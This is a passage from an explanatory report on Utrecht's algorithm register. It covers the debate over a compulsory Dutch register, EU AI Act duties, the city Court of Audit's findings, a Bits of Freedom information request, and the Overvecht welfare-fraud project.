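An earlier cabinet had told the Tweede Kamer that it would make an algorithm register compulsory for public bodies. In 2023 Centric expected this requirement in 2025 at the earliest. The state secretary for digitalisation aimed to have the register filled by the end of 2025 without making it compulsory, but members of parliament doubted that this would happen. In a Tweede Kamer motion, Six Dijkstra noted that the register was still very sparsely filled and called on every ministry to send, before the summer of 2025, a plan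 for registering its impactful algorithms, including those that select people for checks.

Parliament also asked whether a legal duty to publish in the register would be advisable. Officials at the interior ministry advised against it in June 2025, preferring what they called binding self-regulation. The state secretary reported on this that September in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). However, a proposal on Internetconsultatie, the government's consultation website, would oblige public bodies to publish in the register, so that people can learn about algorithms behind decisions that affect them. In June 2026 dozens of municipalities still had not joined, and there is no sign that a general duty has taken effect since.

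### What the EU AI Act requires

European law does require registration, but for a much smaller group of systems. Article 49(3) of the AI Act requires public bodies to register their use of high-risk AI, such as systems that judge whether people qualify for public benefits, in an EU database. *Dutch Algoritmeregister*, a guide by the software supplier Hermiq, distinguishes this database from the Dutch register. Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems. The February 2026 edition of the human rights assessment, *IAMA* (2026), marks the questions that help them do so.

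The Act takes effect in stages, and these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) still expected the Act to apply in full in the second half of 2026. That same month, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties, to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as those that assess benefit claims. A city should take the date from the current text of the Act, because older guidance still gives the original one.

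Utrecht has not classed any of its 45 algorithms as high-risk AI, so by its own assessment it has nothing to enter in the EU database. That assessment may be right for many of them, because the EU AI Act does not treat a program as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote. The Act probably doesn't cover the address checks, for example, which Centric describes as decision trees. The Act therefore cannot replace the national register, which also covers simple programs with serious consequences.

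### Should registration be compulsory?

The main argument for making registration compulsory is that residents' access to information should not depend on where they live. Someone in Utrecht can read how the city processes a change of address, while someone in Nieuwegein finds nothing in the register. A voluntary register also depends most on the organisations with the least reason to cooperate. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks registration could be made compulsory, starting with the riskiest algorithms, and wants a deadline for registering those.

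The interior ministry's officials objected that a law would slow things down, take a lot of time and money, and need an expensive system of supervision. The justice and asylum ministries, which have more than 40 agencies between them, told the Tweede Kamer in July 2025 that careful documentation took a lot of effort. But by then those agencies had finished their inventories and planned to publish all their impactful algorithms by the end of the year. If organisations of that size can do it, the effort and expense are a better reason to give small municipalities more time and ready-made templates than to exempt them.

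Secrecy is a stronger objection in a few cases, because fraudsters can adapt if a city publishes the indicators it uses to find fraud. The government accepts this in a letter to the Tweede Kamer and allows organisations to leave out sensitive indicators or, if necessary, the whole algorithm, provided they can justify it. A law could include the same exception, but someone independent would need to examine the justification, because the algorithms that select people for checks are the ones that led parliament to ask for a register.

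A legal duty to register algorithms would not by itself make the entries informative. An organisation under a deadline can fill every field with a standard paragraph. Utrecht's entry on address changes has all its main fields filled in, but residents cannot learn from it which checks they face. The officials are right that supervision would be expensive, but without it a law would mostly add entries. A duty limited to high-risk and impactful algorithms would cost less to supervise. In June 2026, a supervisor would have had 694 entries to examine instead of 1,450, plus any added by organisations missing from the register.

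## What auditors and outside groups found when they checked

In March 2025 the Utrecht Court of Audit finished its plan for a study of the city's algorithms. Two days later, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom asked the city for the assessments of some of them. The Court could interview officials about their work, while Bits of Freedom could only request documents, as anyone can.

### How the Court of Audit did its study

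The Court (Rekenkamer Utrecht) had already considered the subject in 2023, but other studies took priority. It usually does most of its own research, but this time it hired the consultancy PBLQ, which worked under its direction. The Court spent about €66,000 on outsourced work in 2025, most of it for this study, according to its annual report for that year, *Enerverend en leerzaam*. That figure excludes the time of its own staff.

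Rekenkamer Utrecht asked how far the city uses algorithms responsibly and what it could learn. To answer this, it examined whether the city's policy set the right conditions, whether departments knew the risks and had done anything about them, who supervised the algorithms, and who accounted for them to the college and the council. For a handful of algorithms, it also asked where the data came from, whether anyone had considered alternatives, and whether the city had checked that the algorithm achieved its purpose.

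The auditors took most of their standards from the Algemene Rekenkamer, the national court of audit. Its framework covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management. It applies four ethical principles to all of these areas: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and transparency. The courts of audit in Rotterdam and Amsterdam had used the same framework, which makes the three cities' results easier to compare.

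The researchers planned to read policy documents, interview the responsible officials, send out questionnaires and discuss a fictional case with council members. They would not ask residents about their experiences. They could therefore find out whether the city had its algorithms under control, but not much about how the algorithms had affected people.

### What the Court found

Rekenkamer Utrecht published its report on 2 December 2025. It called the register a progressive step, since many Dutch municipalities still have none. However, it also found that the register gave insufficient information, for instance on the risks of each algorithm, and that the information should be more current and concrete. The city also does not explain publicly how it decides that an algorithm is impactful.

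The Court wrote approvingly that the register included all the impactful algorithms the city uses, 45 in total. Without public criteria, outsiders cannot check whether the register is complete. The total also seems to include the seven algorithms that the city had stopped using.

Departments applied the central guidelines unevenly. The researchers found one algorithm that ran without human intervention, although the city wants a person to make every decision. The Court did not identify this algorithm in its press release or public summary. The city appears to have more than one, because the register entries on address changes and basic parking permits both describe automatic approval.

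The city also kept poor track of whether departments made the improvements that came out of an ethics assessment. Its internal auditors had found much the same nearly two years earlier.

Departments should also identify the risks of an algorithm, take measures against them, and then check whether the measures work, but they often neglected the last step. For example, a department might fear that a model selects too many people from one group and tell its staff to look critically at the results. Unless someone later compares who was selected and who was not, the department cannot know whether the instruction helped. The Court blamed the freedom departments have in this area and a lack of training.

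The council received only general information, though its members wanted more specific and current details. This was partly because the city's policy set no goals for its use of algorithms. The city therefore had no indicators for measuring progress, and departments had little to report to the directors or the college.

The researchers looked closely at five algorithms, too few to estimate a failure rate for the other 40. But the Court's 2024 study of information security supports their main diagnosis. It reached a similar conclusion, that the city's central administration often has little control over what departments do. If so, better rules for algorithms will not be enough.

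Other municipalities have comparable problems. According to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), the intended users of the interior ministry's guide to the rules for algorithms often don't know about it or find it too complex, entries in the national register are incomplete, and algorithms bought from suppliers are overlooked.

### What happened to the recommendations

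The Court made three recommendations, which it set out on one page in Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Rapport ‘Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes’*.

| Subject | What the city should do |
|---|---|
| Register | Improve the entries and distinguish more clearly between impactful and small algorithms |
| Risk control | Direct departments more from the centre, make Uthiek assessments less optional and offer thorough training |
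| Accountability | Set clear indicators and agree with the council what information it will receive |

The council adopted all three unanimously in January 2026. The college drew up a plan to carry them out, and the Court announced it would respond to it by letter later that year. It is unclear what the plan has changed so far.

The council also voted unanimously on earlier reports, with very different results, so the unanimous vote is not much of a guide to what will follow. After the vote on information security in March 2025, the college produced a plan within about two months, which Rekenkamer Utrecht praised for giving concrete measures for every recommendation. After the vote on mental health in February 2024, a programme did not appear until June 2025, and the Rekenkamer found that the city's ambitions still did not match the money available.

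Every year the city adds an overview of the council's decisions to its annual accounts. Rekenkamer Utrecht (2025) concluded from the 2024 overview that the council lacked a complete and current picture of how the recommendations were being carried out. The city often did not explain their status, and the overview was less informative than the year before. In September 2025 the college promised to improve it, aiming for the next accounts.

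The Court may have less capacity for future audits. In 2025 it had 4.8 full-time posts, enough for three or four studies a year. Castenmiller (2026) reported in *Waarom bezuinigen op de rekenkamer?* that Utrecht's new coalition planned to cut the Court's budget considerably. The council would then depend more on what the college chose to tell it, one of the problems the Court had just described.

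### What Bits of Freedom asked for

In *Impact assessments van algoritmes* (2025), Bits of Freedom used the Woo, the Dutch Open Government Act, to request every impact assessment and bias analysis of the city's algorithms for detecting fraud or profiling people, whether done by the city or by someone else. The request covered algorithms that the city had used since the start of 2022 and that processed residents' personal data. Bits of Freedom also asked for the date of each assessment, the type of algorithm and the period of use. It added that an algorithm could still count as profiling if a person was involved in the decision.

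The city first sent Bits of Freedom a link to the register and a list of algorithms that it would include, and let the group add to the list. This is a sensible use of a register, because people need to know what exists before they can request documents about it. The final list had six algorithms: the fraud project in the Overvecht neighbourhood, a program that matches job seekers with vacancies, a burglary predictor, and three sets of risk indicators for drug premises, money laundering through property, and young people drawn into drug crime.

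| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 March | Bits of Freedom submits its request |
| 28 March | The city sends public sources and its list of algorithms |
| 24 April | The city postpones its decision to consult other organisations named in the files |
| 9 May | The city announces that it will decide in parts |
| 13 May | First decision, on files about welfare, work and public safety |
| 2 July | Second decision, on files about permits and enforcement |

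In its first decision, *1e Woo-deelbesluit impact assessments fraudedetectie- en profileringsalgoritmes* (2025), Gemeente Utrecht admitted that it had missed the deadline, even after a two-week extension, because the search took longer than expected. Bits of Freedom examined the ten largest Dutch municipalities and found that eight, including Utrecht, exceeded the legal time limit.

The city was generous in other respects. It released some emails, although the request was mainly about formal assessments, and searched the enforcement department for algorithms not on the agreed list.

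Judging by the titles of the released files, the city seems to have written a new DPIA for the job-matching program in March 2025, which suggests that it updates some of its assessments. None of the titles mentions a bias analysis or the human rights assessment IAMA, though Bits of Freedom had asked for both. A DPIA or an ethics assessment may include a bias analysis. The titles don't mention the burglary predictor either, and the city did not explain in its letter whether it had never assessed the program separately or had failed to find the file.

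### The Overvecht welfare-fraud project

The Overvecht project, which ran from December 2019 to March 2022, is a good test of the register because the city has described it in several places. The city's work and income department and its civil registry took part, as did the national benefits agencies, the immigration service, the police and Toeslagen, the office at the centre of the childcare benefits scandal.

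*LSI-Overvecht* (Van Lieshout and Linssen, 2022), a study by the city's own research department, explains how the partners chose whom to check. Each partner searched its own files for addresses that raised questions, for example because someone on welfare had several cars or an unusual number of bank accounts, or because there had been a tip. The partners uploaded these addresses separately to a secure system, and a data analyst combined them into one list of about 1,500 to 1,600 addresses, sorted by how many partners had named each one.

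Only addresses named by more than one partner qualified. The project leaders selected 10 to 15 of these addresses for each meeting, partly so that every partner had its turn. The partners then added information from their own files and discussed whether there was enough reason for an investigation or a home visit. Officials usually visited in pairs and asked the resident to sign a consent form before they entered.

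The algorithm therefore did little more than count. Each partner used its own judgement to choose addresses beforehand, and officials used theirs to make decisions afterwards.

In the Algorithm Register's *Anti-fraud* entry, by contrast, the city says that privacy is not at risk because the algorithm "does not work with personal data but with profiles of objects". The city also says it used only criteria that could not possibly lead to discrimination or ethnic profiling, but it does not list them.

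The difference probably arises because the entry describes one step instead of the whole project. Van Lieshout and Linssen write that the partners matched only addresses, and the city may have regarded an address as an object. But the partners had selected those addresses because of what they knew about the people living there, and they later added more about those people. The statement about discrimination also covers only one step. Counting how often an address appears may be neutral, but if a partner had picked its addresses unfairly, the combined list would have been unfair too. The study's examples are bank accounts, cars and tips, not nationality, and the entry leaves them all out.

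Parts of the entry are also hard to reconcile. The city lists a DPIA, an assessment meant for personal data, and includes leaks of residents' personal data among the risks it wants to prevent. It gives the starting date as January 2021, more than a year after the project began. Perhaps the partners started using the algorithm later, but the city does not explain the gap. It also does not mention home visits.

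The list of files released to Bits of Freedom includes an ethics assessment, a DPIA, a separate report on a privacy assessment, general documentation, a final report and a record of destruction.

The city's register refers to an Uthiek assessment of the project. But according to van Lieshout and Linssen, Utrecht University's Data School assessed the project's ethics before the college decided to take part, and so before the Uthiek team existed. The Data School concluded that the project was well thought out and could succeed if the partners were careful. The city listed only one ethics assessment of the project for release, so it may have labelled the university's work as an Uthiek assessment in the register.

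The file name of the DPIA contains the date 12 August 2022, five months after the project ended. That may only be when somebody saved the file, and the other privacy report may be older. A DPIA should be done before the processing starts, but the register entry only lists "DPIA", so readers cannot tell from it whether this one was. The file name of the record of destruction contains the date 9 January 2023. The record presumably documents the deletion of project data, which the register entry does not mention, although residents whose addresses were on the list would want to know about it.

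#### Did the project work?

The final report contains figures that the city could easily have put in the register. The partners discussed 184 addresses in 15 meetings, dropped 25 and investigated 159. They reclaimed €142,775 in benefits across 33 cases, or about €4,300 per case, and imposed five fines totalling €992. They also corrected underpayments to residents in four cases, totalling €3,744.

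Van Lieshout and Linssen called the project effective and very valuable, but their evidence is thin. The council had been promised an independent study with a cost-benefit analysis, but the pandemic disrupted the project, some partners did not want such an extensive study, and privacy rules kept the city from using their data. Instead, the researchers interviewed 13 people who had worked on the project, and no residents. They reported that there had been no complaints about the home visits, but also quoted a participant who said that people were often glad when the visitors left.

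Without a comparison, no one can tell whether the partners found more errors with the combined list than they would have with their ordinary checks. Two participants doubted that the list added much to their own methods.

The interviews are more convincing on how scrutiny burdened the people working under it. Aldermen and council members had asked many questions because of the childcare benefits scandal and fears of ethnic profiling. This delayed the start, and some participants felt distrusted throughout. The scrutiny also led the city to ask the teams to look out for residents who needed help, which other municipalities had not done in such projects. The teams found a bedridden old man whose hosts could no longer care for him, and got him support.

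### The legal review under the AI Act

Bits of Freedom also asked whether Utrecht had ever used an algorithm that would count as an "unacceptable risk", the class of uses that the EU's AI Act bans. The city did not answer yes or no. It replied that the legal consultancy ICTRecht had assessed the risk class of the algorithms in its register before the Act came into force, and referred the group to ICTRecht's report.

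An outside opinion is valuable here because the city has not classed any of its entries as high-risk AI and would take on extra duties if it did. Anyone can now compare ICTRecht's classification of each algorithm with its category in the register. If the two differ, the city should explain why. It would have been more helpful to give the result in the letter or in the register entries.

The review left some questions open. The released files include a second version of a memo on the AI Act from 29 January 2025, and several documents about Zicht op Ondermijning, a programme concerned with organised crime. The three sets of risk indicators belong to this programme. One email has "Random Force-AI modellen" in its title, probably a slip for "random forest", a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The Act covers machine learning, so officials had good reason to look at these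 models again.

The city had assessed the three sets of indicators only together, not separately. This is efficient if they use the same data and methods, but a joint assessment has to address how wrongly suspecting a teenager differs from wrongly suspecting something about a building.

### What the city blacked out, and whether it should publish more

The city blacked out names and contact details, VAT numbers that companies had supplied in confidence, information affecting its own finances, and officials' personal opinions in internal discussions. It also removed passages about how it carries out inspections.

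In July, Utrecht released two data protection impact assessments and a third document about enforcing rules on property and housing, all with parts missing. The city explained in *2e Woo-deelbesluit impact assessments fraudedetectie- en profileringsalgoritmes* (2025) that it had removed the indicators and how officials interpret them, because property owners could otherwise change their behaviour and avoid checks.

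This is plausible, but discrimination would also show up in the indicators. The city could keep the exact indicators secret and still publish which personal characteristics it had ruled out and whether its checks affected some groups more than others, neither of which would help a dishonest landlord much.

Bits of Freedom considers GDPR compliance essential because algorithms often process data on a large scale. A register entry can tell residents that a DPIA exists, but they need to read the DPIA itself to judge whether the city took the risks seriously. The Overvecht entry supports this, because its claim about personal data is less reassuring once one reads how the partners chose the addresses.

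Publishing assessments routinely would also save work. The city took 15 weeks to answer one request in full, and had to find the files, consult other organisations and black out passages. If officials prepared a public version when they finished an assessment, they would do this work once, while they still remembered the project. They might write less frankly, which is why the Woo protects personal opinions in internal discussions. The city could leave those opinions out and still publish the facts, the risks and the advice.

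The city committed to publishing the files that Bits of Freedom obtained on its website within two weeks of each decision, so it only has to link to them from the register. The city last changed the register's Overvecht entry on 5 September 2025, almost four months after the first decision, and kept the statement that the algorithm did not use personal data.
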